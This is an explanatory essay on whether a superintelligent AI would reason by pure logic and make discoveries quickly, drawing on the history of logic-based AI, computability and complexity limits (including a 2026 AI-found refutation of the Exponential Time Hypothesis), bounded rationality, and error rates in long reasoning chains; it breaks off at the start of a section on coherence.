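# Would Superhuman AI Be Purely Logical, and Would It Make Discoveries Fast?

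## What is the claim about purely logical minds, and where did it come from?

Superintelligence is the usual name for a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Philosophers, computer scientists and novelists have described such minds for decades. In many of their descriptions, the machine reasons by strict logic, makes no mistakes and sees at once everything the evidence implies, so scientific questions that have occupied people for generations are settled within days. Some people fear advanced AI because they expect a mind like that, while others dismiss superintelligence because they think no such mind could exist.

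Both reactions treat the picture as a single claim. It contains at least four:

- A smarter mind is consistent: its beliefs, preferences and actions do not work against each other. Decision theorists call this coherence.
- A smarter mind is free of error: its conclusions are true and its calculations come out right.
- A smarter mind gets far more out of the same evidence than a human would.
- A smarter mind makes discoveries quickly, in calendar time and not only in steps of thought.

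Any of these can hold without the others. A clock that runs ten minutes fast is consistent but always wrong. A pocket calculator rarely makes errors, but it doesn't discover anything. Linus Pauling worked out the alpha helix, one of the basic structures of proteins, in 1951, and two years later published a three-stranded model of DNA that got elementary chemistry wrong. People can also make discoveries using contradictory assumptions. Early users of calculus treated infinitely small quantities as nonzero when dividing by them and as zero when dropping them from the answer. Critics objected at the time, but the method worked.

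How much is learned from each piece of evidence also doesn't determine how fast discoveries are made. Einstein derived gravitational waves from his equations in 1916, but detectors first registered one in 2015. A robotic laboratory that tests a hundred thousand compounds a week might find a drug quickly while its operators learn almost nothing from any single test. So if someone proved that no machine can be infallible, for example, we would learn very little about how fast machines will make discoveries.

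### Superintelligence, language models and Lean

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a paper that doubts the benefits people expect from such systems, quotes his description of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. Bostrom does not mention logic, and he leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious.

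In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that the group far outperforms any existing organisation or individual across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. These forms fit the four claims poorly. A fast copy of a human brain would keep that human's inconsistencies and make the same mistakes sooner. The members of a collective could disagree with one another. Quality superintelligence most suggests better reasoning, but Bostrom did not define it as flawless reasoning.

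*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* also objects to the word "smarter". Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees each have abilities that suit their own lives, so intelligence looks more like many separate dimensions than a single scale. The paper also suggests that a mind at the top of every dimension might need so much computation that its answer to a problem like climate change would come too late. No estimate of the computing time supports this conjecture, but it is useful because it describes a mind that reasons superbly and still takes a long time to make discoveries.

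The AI systems most relevant to these questions today are language models. Engineers train these models to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing, and then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They do not build the models from rules of logic. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, so it can try an approach, find a fault and start again.

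Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or an AI writes a mathematical proof in Lean's formal notation, and a program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. That is about as close to pure logic as working software gets, but the checker only determines whether a proof is valid, so a person or another program still has to come up with the proof.

### Reasoning as calculation

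The hope of turning thought into a kind of arithmetic goes back at least to the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. He wanted a notation, which he called a universal characteristic, with a sign for every simple idea and combinations of signs for complex ones. Two people in a dispute could then write out their premises and say "let us calculate". Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (1901, translated 2012) collects the letters in which Leibniz promoted the scheme. In one, from 1679 or 1680, he imagines a form of writing with which people "could calculate in every sort of matter". In another, from about 1690, he tells the Duke of Hanover of his ideas for "reducing all human reasoning to a species of calculus".

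Leibniz wanted signs for every subject that would let people work out facts they would otherwise have to memorize. He pointed out that binary notation already does this for arithmetic. Users of decimal numbers learn by heart that three times three is nine, but in binary they can work it out from the signs, since 11 times 11 is 110 plus 11, which makes 1001.

Leibniz is one of the few people who asserted something close to the full picture. He expected a single notation, the characteristic, to make errors visible and to produce discoveries. According to Couturat, he credited his own advances in mathematics to well-chosen symbols and regarded the calculus as a sample of the characteristic. The calculus is an awkward example, because mathematicians were still repairing its foundations in the nineteenth century. Leibniz also meant the characteristic to help human minds, which can hold only a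 few ideas at once, and was not describing a superior mind that would need no help.

George Boole, a largely self-taught English mathematician, worked out how to do logic as algebra in a booklet and then in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854). In his system, a letter stands for a class of things, and multiplying two letters picks out whatever belongs to both classes. Let x be humans, y mortal things, and z things that need food. Then "all humans are mortal" becomes x = xy, because picking the mortals out of the humans leaves all the humans. Likewise, "all mortal things need food" becomes y = yz. Substitution gives x = xy = x(yz) = (xy)z = xz, which means that all humans need food. Each step follows the rules of algebra, so reaching the conclusion doesn't require thinking about humans or food.

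Boole believed he was describing operations of the mind, but he also knew that people reason badly. Deduction was never his whole subject, since he meant to give a foundation for the theory of probabilities as well as for logic, as his book's full title states. Peckhaus (2024), in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, asks whether Leibniz influenced modern logic at all or only anticipated it, so a direct line of influence from Leibniz through Boole to the computer is uncertain. Leibniz's most significant logical writings were not published until the early twentieth century, decades after Boole's death.

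Deduction appealed to the people who first tried to program intelligence because it guarantees that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The same rules work in geometry and in law, and a machine can apply them by looking only at the shapes of the symbols, which computers do well. Clever people proved theorems, so it seemed natural to assume, wrongly, that a machine that could prove them could easily do everything else. Programmers had a machine that could find proofs decades before they had one that could reliably recognise a cat.

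The proof-finding machine was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built in 1955 and 1956. They had it try to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. The same account equates the program with a talented mathematician, which is generous because the theorems are elementary and it failed to prove 14 of them.

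The Logic Theorist, often cited as the start of AI as pure logic, used rules of thumb to search for proofs in logic. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) contrast it with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran, and say that it relies heavily on heuristics similar to those of human problem solvers. The program worked backwards from the theorem to be proved, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that resembled it, and could easily miss a proof that existed.

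They accepted that risk because blind search is practical only for short proofs. With ten possible moves at each step, a twenty-step proof is one of 10^20 sequences. Rules of thumb delay this problem but don't remove it. Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but did not scale up, which a textbook extract from Taylor & Francis attributes to the same combinatorial explosion.

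John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, came much closer to saying that thinking is deduction. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), which he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, describes an "advice taker", a program that would hold everything it knew as sentences in a formal language. He complained that logic was only the subject matter of the Logic Theorist, while its know-how was in the program code. The advice taker's know-how would also be written as sentences, so a user could improve the program just by telling it things.

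McCarthy's example is a trip to the airport. The premises are that I am at my desk, the desk and the car are at home, I can walk around the home and drive around the county, and I want to be at the airport. The program deduces that I should walk to the car and then drive. When it deduces a command, it carries it out. McCarthy and Minsky reported from MIT that they were developing a programming language for the project. That language became Lisp, which was the main language of AI research for many years.

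In the paper's central definition, McCarthy wrote that a program has common sense if it deduces, without being prompted, "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it hears and already knows. The words "immediate" and "sufficiently wide" limit the requirement, so the program need not deduce every consequence, an idealisation that philosophers call logical omniscience. McCarthy also did not promise a machine without error. He said he aimed for a program that learns from experience as well as humans do, and he thought it would need some notion of partial success, because clear successes on difficult problems are too rare to learn from.

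### Why logic-based AI stalled

Twenty-five years later, the advice taker had almost no common sense. McCarthy (1983), in *What is common sense and what programs need it*, admitted that after three decades of AI research nobody understood well the knowledge and reasoning that common sense requires.

McCarthy himself had found one obstacle, the frame problem, which he and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot represents the world in logical sentences and paints a block red. It can deduce that the block is now red, but not that the block is still on the table or that the door is still shut, because neither follows from the sentence about painting. The programmer has to add that painting does not move blocks, does not open doors, and so on. With a hundred kinds of action and a thousand kinds of fact, that could mean a hundred thousand extra sentences about what actions do not change.

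The natural repair is a default rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic can't accommodate such a rule, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. People reason differently. When we hear that Tweety is a bird, we assume that Tweety flies, but we drop the assumption if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. So researchers invented logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how these logics could go wrong. In their example, somebody loads a gun, waits a while and shoots a man. The new logics could not rule out that the gun unloads itself during the wait and the man lives, because this outcome breaks the default rule exactly as many times as the sensible one, in which the gun stays loaded and the man dies. Logicians later found solutions that cover a large range of cases, so the technical frame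 problem did not end the approach. A broader worry remained about how a reasoner with millions of beliefs picks out the few that matter without going through them all.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the whole approach was wrong. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the last edition of a critique from 1972, Dreyfus (1992) argued that people get through ordinary situations by skill, having bodies and a feel for what matters, and that nobody can spell these out as a list of facts and rules. This is a strong argument against the advice taker, but a weaker one against a system that learns skills from examples. Dreyfus had more sympathy for neural networks than for logic, though he doubted they would generalise as people do.

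McDermott's change of mind is perhaps more telling, because he had spent years on the logical programme. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) criticised the effort to write out commonsense knowledge in first-order logic, which Hayes had begun with a manifesto in 1978. He argued that progress had been skimpy because the effort wrongly assumed that a large part of reasoning is deduction. A doctor who sees a child's rash and infers measles, for example, has not deduced it, because the premises could all be true and the child could have an allergy instead.

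The bluntest statement of the view that reasoning is deduction comes from its opponents. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, a commentary that largely sides with McDermott, describes the logicists as believing that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. An unsigned reply in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), defends a weaker claim. It quotes McDermott's remark that "very few interesting inferences are deductions" and answers that the test should instead be which inferences a machine can usefully carry out by deduction.

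The reply's example is a triangle with equal sides. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that the angles must also be equal by picturing the triangle. Since Euclid, the same inference can also be made by deduction, which a machine can perform. According to the reply, each new part of the world took years of foundational work and painfully slow progress to make deductive, and everyday physics would be no exception, so patience was needed. Forty years on, that looks right about mathematics, where Lean is very much the kind of tool the reply had in mind. It looks wrong about common sense, where the foundations never came and language models got much further by learning from text.

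The largest attempt to build a logical mind was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His staff typed in common sense by hand in a logical language, with statements such as that people are awake when they eat and that a dead person does not buy things. The collection grew to tens of millions of statements. The staff gave up on making all of it consistent and divided it into "microtheories" that had to be consistent only within themselves, so that vampires could exist in one and not in another. They thus dropped the first of the four claims for practical reasons. Cyc found some commercial uses but never became generally intelligent. Liu (2025) titled a history of it *Cyc: Obituary for the Greatest Monument to Logical AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Lenat did not see it as a dead end, and Lenat and Marcus (2023) discuss what language models might learn from it.

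### Spock and the ideal Bayesian

The idea of the purely logical mind outlasted the research programme in two different forms. One is a fictional character, Mr. Spock of *Star Trek*. He is half Vulcan, and Vulcans are aliens who suppress their emotions and try to live by logic. Most people who imagine a logical superintelligence probably knew of Spock, or one of the many characters he inspired, long before they came across an argument about AI.

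Galef (2011), in a talk transcribed as *Communicating rationality to the public*, argued that Spock is not rational. She calls him a Straw Vulcan, a term from the website TV Tropes for a character whom writers set up as the logical one so that a more emotional character can save the day. She divides rationality into epistemic rationality, which means forming beliefs that are as accurate as possible, and instrumental rationality, which means acting in the way most likely to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

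By that standard, Spock does badly. In one episode, his shuttle crashes on a hostile planet, and he has the crew show off its superior weapons, expecting the inhabitants to see reason and flee. They get angry and attack, which Spock calls illogical. But he has had years of evidence that other people do not behave like Vulcans, and ignoring evidence is a failure of reasoning. In another episode, he declines to analyze a strange object because he has insufficient information, but a rational agent would weigh the drawbacks of waiting against the likely value of learning more. When Kirk beats him at chess, Spock calls Kirk's play illogical, even though an approach that wins can't be the wrong way to play.

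Galef defends intuition, though it makes characteristic mistakes. Half of a class at Princeton got the price of a ball wrong when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. A chess master who glances at a board and sees mate in three is also using intuition, trained by thousands of games. Being rational includes knowing when to trust each method.

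She makes two points about emotion. The first is that goals have to come from somewhere, and a mind that did not care about any outcome would have no reason to do anything. The second concerns a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose brain injury had cut off his emotional reactions to his own thoughts but left his other abilities intact. Offered a pen or a cheap wallet as a gift, he took about twenty minutes to choose the wallet, then left a message asking to swap it for the pen. This is good evidence about human brains, which seem to compare options partly by how they feel, but it does not show that every possible mind needs feelings. A chess program, for example, ranks its moves by a number. Any decision-maker does need some way to rank outcomes, and logic alone will not provide one.

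If "rational" means whatever works best, as it does in this defence of rationality, nobody can be too rational, and no failure can count against rationality, because any failure can be blamed on somebody doing it badly. Galef more or less accepts this at the end of her talk. It is a fair way to use the word, but it means we learn nothing about how a future machine would think by calling it perfectly rational.

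Early writers on superintelligence did not take Spock as their model. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI. In *Why Spock Is Not Rational*, a chapter he wrote for a work on the intelligence explosion, he retells the shuttle episode, credits Galef, and agrees that it is irrational to expect logical behaviour from plainly illogical beings. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability.

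His own ideal was the perfect Bayesian reasoner, the other form in which the logical mind survived. Such a reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it by a fixed rule. Given evidence E, the new probability of a hypothesis H is P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Suppose one person in a hundred has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who do not. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 9%. The appeal is the same as with Boole's algebra. Once the starting probabilities are set, the rule determines exactly how uncertain the reasoner should be, without anyone having to use judgement.

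Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, argued over how much we can learn about real minds from this ideal. Ben Goertzel, who used probability theory in the AI systems he was building, objected to the mathematics behind the ideal. Cox's axioms, one well-known justification for it, assume roughly that a reasoner who reaches a conclusion by two routes will give it the same probability both times. Goertzel pointed out that only a mind with unlimited computing power could guarantee this. A finite mind breaks the assumption, so the proof based on it does not apply to that mind.

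Muehlhauser replied that nobody has infinite computing power and that the theory is an ideal that finite beings can approximate. He thought science works better than faith or tradition because it approximates that ideal more closely. If he wanted an AI with the most accurate possible model of the world, he would build it on computable approximations of Bayesian decision theory and of Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. He also said that no machine will use the ideal methods in practice. He claimed only that they are optimal given infinite computation, and added that even this needs qualifications.

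Muehlhauser did not promise a flawless machine, but he assumed that a reasoner improves as it gets closer to the Bayesian ideal. Goertzel disagreed mainly with that assumption. He said we have no theorem establishing the best way to reason about uncertain matters when computing power is very limited, and explicitly using the rules of probability might not be it. Goertzel seems to have had the stronger argument on that narrower point. Muehlhauser cited the success of science as evidence, but a method can succeed for many reasons besides its resemblance to Bayes' rule, and he had no theorem for reasoners with finite computing power either.

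## Could any physical mind reason without error?

Goertzel objected that the Bayesian ideal suits only a mind with unlimited computing power. The ideal requires that much power because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner believes every logical consequence of what it believes. If such a reasoner accepts the axioms of arithmetic, it already believes every theorem that follows from them, so it could never learn anything from a proof. If it knows the rules of chess, it also knows whether White can force a win.

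No finite reasoner can be logically omniscient, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Even one belief has infinitely many consequences, since "it is raining" implies "it is raining or two is odd", "it is raining or four is odd" and so on, and a finite memory can't hold them all. A more modest ideal is a mind that works out any consequence as soon as somebody asks for it. But working out consequences takes time, and the time varies enormously between questions that look alike. A laptop multiplies two 500-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second. Nobody has published a method that would recover the primes from the product within a lifetime on existing computers, even though the product determines them. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that such differences in computing time matter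 to philosophy as well as engineering, and he counts logical omniscience among the problems they help with.

### What Gödel and Turing proved

Some questions are out of a machine's reach no matter how much time it has. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and simple enough for a program to list, then some statement of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Such axioms also can't prove their own consistency.

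In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. Either way, H's prediction about D is wrong, so H can't exist.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no machine, however clever, will ever compute a function that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, cannot. Any machine is a physical system. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could simulate any physical system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Nobody can prove this as a theorem, but physicists know of no exception.

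The argument applies to brains as much as to computers, so it doesn't limit machines to human level. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose disagreed. They argued that a human mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true, while a machine that follows the axioms cannot. But the statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, and people have no infallible way of telling whether they are. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. When a mathematician has good reason to trust some axioms, a machine can add their consistency as a further axiom and continue reasoning.

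Turing's proof also concerns only programs that must always answer. A program that may reply "I don't know" can predict whether other programs stop without ever being wrong. Lean is somewhat similar. If its core has no bugs, it accepts only valid proofs, but it can't find a proof of every truth. So a mind can't answer every mathematical question without error, but it can avoid error quite easily if it is willing to say "I don't know".

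### Three hundred yes-or-no choices

Most problems that people care about are solvable in principle, but solving them may take too long. The standard example is satisfiability, which Port explains with a party in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, a commentary for Estonian radio. Sofia will come only if Valter is invited and his brother Viktor is not, Uncle Eduard and Oskar can't both come, and so on. The problem is to determine whether any guest list satisfies all the rules. Each person is either on the list or off it, so n people give 2^n possible lists. With 300 people, there are about 2 × 10^90 lists. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so no computer will ever go through them all.

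There are too many possible lists to try them all, but other methods may still solve the problem. Suppose each rule involves at most two people. A program can put Eduard on the list and follow the consequences: Oskar is off, so Oskar's wife is off, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, the program takes Eduard off and follows those consequences. If both choices fail, no list works. If one succeeds, the program can keep it and move on to somebody whose place is still undecided, without ever reopening the earlier choices. It can do this for 300 guests in a moment. Similarly, a stack of 300 index cards has far more than 10^90 possible orders, but people can sort it without trying them all.

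If a rule may involve three people, the problem is called 3-SAT, and nobody knows a method for solving it that is always fast. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method, and NP is the class for which we can quickly check a proposed solution. The guest-list problem is in NP because anyone can quickly check a list against the rules. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so it has a fast method only if P = NP. Most experts think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

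Better algorithms still help a great deal. In August 2026 the best guaranteed method took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), a web page that tracks the record. For 300 variables that is about 10^35 steps instead of 10^90. A computer that takes 10^18 steps a second would need more than two billion years, so the worst formulas of this size were still impractical to solve. Practical formulas are usually much easier. Chip designers routinely solve formulas with many thousands of variables, because real circuits have structure that a solver can exploit.

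The ideal Bayesian faces the same problem. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which uncertain facts depend directly on which others. Such a network can represent the party problem. A fair coin toss decides whether each guest is invited, each rule has a node that is true if the tosses respect that rule, and a last node is true if all the rule nodes are. For n guests, the probability that the last node is true is the number of acceptable guest lists divided by 2^n. A reasoner who could always calculate this exactly would always know whether an acceptable list exists.

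Three years later Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating such probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. But both results are about worst-case networks. If the diagram has no loops, exact inference is fast. Approximations without guaranteed accuracy work on many networks with loops, and a reasoner can often choose a model of the world that it can calculate with. So Cooper's proof shows only that, if P ≠ NP, no method is both exact and fast on every network.

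### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not rule out a method that solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^√n steps, which is only about 160,000 steps for 300 variables. People who wanted to show that problems are hard in a more useful sense needed a stronger assumption.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Its original form, as given in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), is that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in about 2^(cn) steps. Researchers have brought the base of the exponential down from 2 to 1.307. If ETH is true, no algorithm can get the base below some floor greater than 1, which might be 1.2 or 1.0001.

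The main reason to believe this was that nobody had come close to refuting it. Beame (2024) pointed out in the lecture notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that after more than 50 years of effort the best algorithms barely improved on brute force, and called it reasonable to conjecture that this is because the problems are so hard. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers relied on ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

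On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, an OpenAI model found the proof on October 16, and the company checked it in Lean the next day. A few hours after the announcement, Anthropic released "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", with a similar result that an internal Claude model had also reached on October 16. Two days later, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called this the week's big news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*.

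The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in about 2^(C · n · log log n / √log n) steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, and the running time no longer has an exponential lower limit. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.97 for a million variables, which saves almost nothing, and it reaches 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

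*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's method works. The algorithm counts a formula's solutions by turning the formula into a network of K nodes, each joined to all the others. Every connection carries a string of bits, and every node has a table that gives a number for each combination of strings on its connections. For each possible way of filling in the strings, you multiply the K numbers from the tables, then add up all the products to get the number of solutions. Doing this directly takes too long, so the algorithm rewrites the sum as many simpler ones, some added and some subtracted, each of which is quick to compute in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and does the same to the merged network.

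Each extra round of this squares the number of nodes, K, that the method can handle and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant factor, which is 1/√2 in the best version. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit shrinks as 1/√log K. This is roughly where the √log n in the running time comes from.

Majdoddin also calculated how large a formula must be before the method beats the older ones. For formulas with as many clauses (rules) as variables, his improved version needs about 2^420 clauses, or 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He proved that algorithms built on the same plan can't beat the older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, whatever their constants. OpenAI's algorithm is built differently, but it needs even larger formulas to beat the older methods, so a usable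 algorithm would need a new idea.

The disproof of ETH also disproved a stronger conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Satisfiability*, a textbook section, describes it as the conjecture that trying all 2^n assignments is the best possible in the worst case. This is now known to be false for clauses of any fixed length, but a version for clauses of unlimited length is still open. P versus NP is also still open, because the new algorithms are far from running in polynomial time.

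The papers that assumed ETH are still right about what follows from it, but their conclusions lost their support, and at least one of those conclusions was wrong. Cluster Editing is the problem of adding or removing at most k links to split a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Cao and Chen conjectured that it has an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in k. Other researchers then showed that no such algorithm exists if ETH is true. After ETH was disproved, the question was open again, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such an algorithm.

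*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the refutation speeds up some well-known network problems, but apparently not versions whose solution must be connected. The natural way to write "connected" as a formula takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the speedup.

Much of the old theory also survives on a weaker assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues return to a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. Under this conjecture, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in only 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed power c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, since n/√log n eventually outgrows n^c for any such c. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. They also list replacements in case this conjecture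 turns out to be false as well.

An argument that no AI could ever do something because 3-SAT takes exponential time would have had a false premise, and hardly anyone would have noticed. The evidence for ETH was largely that clever people had tried for decades and failed, which reflected their own limits as well as the difficulty of the problem. Some experts had never been convinced. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

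The practical conclusion still holds without its premise. Nobody can solve a hard 300-variable formula any faster than before, and Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody would see immediate consequences. Some limits don't depend on an unproved assumption. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board takes exponential time as n grows. Anyone who argues from complexity to a limit on AI should therefore say whether the limit is a theorem or a conjecture, and whether it applies at problem sizes that matter.

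### Reasoning well with limited time

If no machine can be perfect, we need another standard to compare it with. Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theorist relied on rules of thumb, proposed an influential one in the 1950s. He argued that people with limited time and information look for an option that is good enough. Somebody selling a house can't know every offer they might get, so they set a price they would be happy with and take the first offer that meets it. Simon called reasoning within such limits bounded rationality. The idea describes people well, but it doesn't specify how high the seller should set the price.

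Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more exact standard in 1995, called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if it does best in a given environment out of all the programs a given machine can run. This standard automatically accounts for the time and other resources that thinking takes. Suppose letters reach a sorting machine every two seconds. One program sorts 99% of letters correctly but needs ten seconds for each, so it handles one letter in five and gets about 20% of the mail right. Another sorts only 90% correctly but takes one second per letter, so it gets 90% of the mail right. The second program is better, even though it makes mistakes on a larger share of the letters it sorts. A bounded-optimal program always exists if there are finitely many to choose from, but finding it might be harder than the original task.

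Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use a similar idea, which they call resource-rational analysis, to explain human thinking. They assume that the mind makes good use of limited computation, work out which strategy would then be best, and compare it with what people do. For example, when asked when George Washington became president, many Americans start from 1776 and adjust upwards, but stop short of the right answer, 1789. The error is systematic, but stopping short might be the best policy if each further adjustment takes more effort than the extra accuracy is worth. By this account, a much smarter mind would still have biases, but smaller ones. The weakness of the approach is that a researcher with enough freedom to choose the assumptions about effort can make almost any mistake look sensible.

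Ordinary probability theory gives every theorem probability 1, even if nobody has proved it yet, so it doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that does. It works like a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the probability the algorithm gives the statement. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

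This one condition implies that the price of every provable statement approaches one dollar and the price of every disprovable statement approaches zero. Prices also come to reflect patterns before proofs are available. If the market hasn't had time to compute some distant digit of pi, its price for "this digit is a 7" will settle near ten cents, as long as no fast strategy can predict the digits any better. This only partly supplies the theorem that Goertzel said in 2012 was missing, because the guarantees concern the long run, the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its prices at any particular moment may contradict one another.

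### Errors in long chains of reasoning

Even a low error rate makes a long chain of reasoning likely to contain a mistake. If a reasoner makes independent mistakes in 0.1% of its steps, the chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about one in 20,000. This looks like a serious objection to the idea that an imperfect machine could solve difficult problems by reasoning.

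If a checker catches and repairs 99% of the mistakes, the error rate per step falls from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, though the reasoner is no better. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to about 99%, and for 10,000 steps it is about 90%. If somebody can check the finished result, the reasoner can instead work unaided and retry until it succeeds, which at a 37% success rate takes fewer than three attempts on average.

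The calculation holds only if the reasoner and the checker tend to make different mistakes. A person who misunderstands a word will usually misunderstand it again on rereading. Lean is valuable because it isn't prone to the same mistakes as whoever wrote the proof, but it can't check whether a formal statement captures what its author meant, and most subjects have no comparable tool.

Hardware errors work the same way. A stray particle can flip a bit in any chip, but John von Neumann showed in the 1950s how to build reliable computers out of unreliable parts. If three copies of a circuit each fail once in a thousand times, independently, and the machine uses the majority result, it is wrong about three times in a million. More copies make failure rarer, but the rate never reaches zero.

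### How far are humans from the limit?

We can't infer from these limits how close people come to them. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that people who worry about AI treat intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated to "perfect omniscience". In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no such extrapolation, because models keep getting more intelligent and will at some point exceed humans. This answers the point about omniscience, but not the separate limit Pinker raises, that a mind can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

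Kaj Sotala makes the same reply more carefully in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that the world is hard to predict, and that looking further ahead can take exponentially more measurement and computation, but argues that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that humans are close to it. In chess, for example, nobody has worked out perfect play, and the best programs still lose games to each other, but no human champion has a realistic chance against them.

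Sotala looks at how human experts think to judge how much better a machine could do. He describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The fire didn't react as expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. The lieutenant at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Sotala argues that years of practice had given him a detailed sense of what a kitchen fire is like, and this one didn't match. A machine could recognise more patterns and simulate more of what might happen next, but it would never be infallible.

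Practice works only with good feedback, though. Sotala cites a list in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly. He says that in some fields experienced people are hardly better than beginners. A better mind might gain the most in those fields, but it might also soon run out of things to learn because the evidence contains so little.

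## Does greater intelligence require consistent beliefs and preferences?

People who work in fields with poor feedback can make the same mistakes for years, but some mistakes can be found without feedback. If a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, we know the forecaster's beliefs are incoherent without waiting to see the weather. According to a popular argument, smarter agents will be more coherent, because incoherent agents give up things they value for nothing in return, and a smarter agent would notice and stop.

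### How inconsistency costs money

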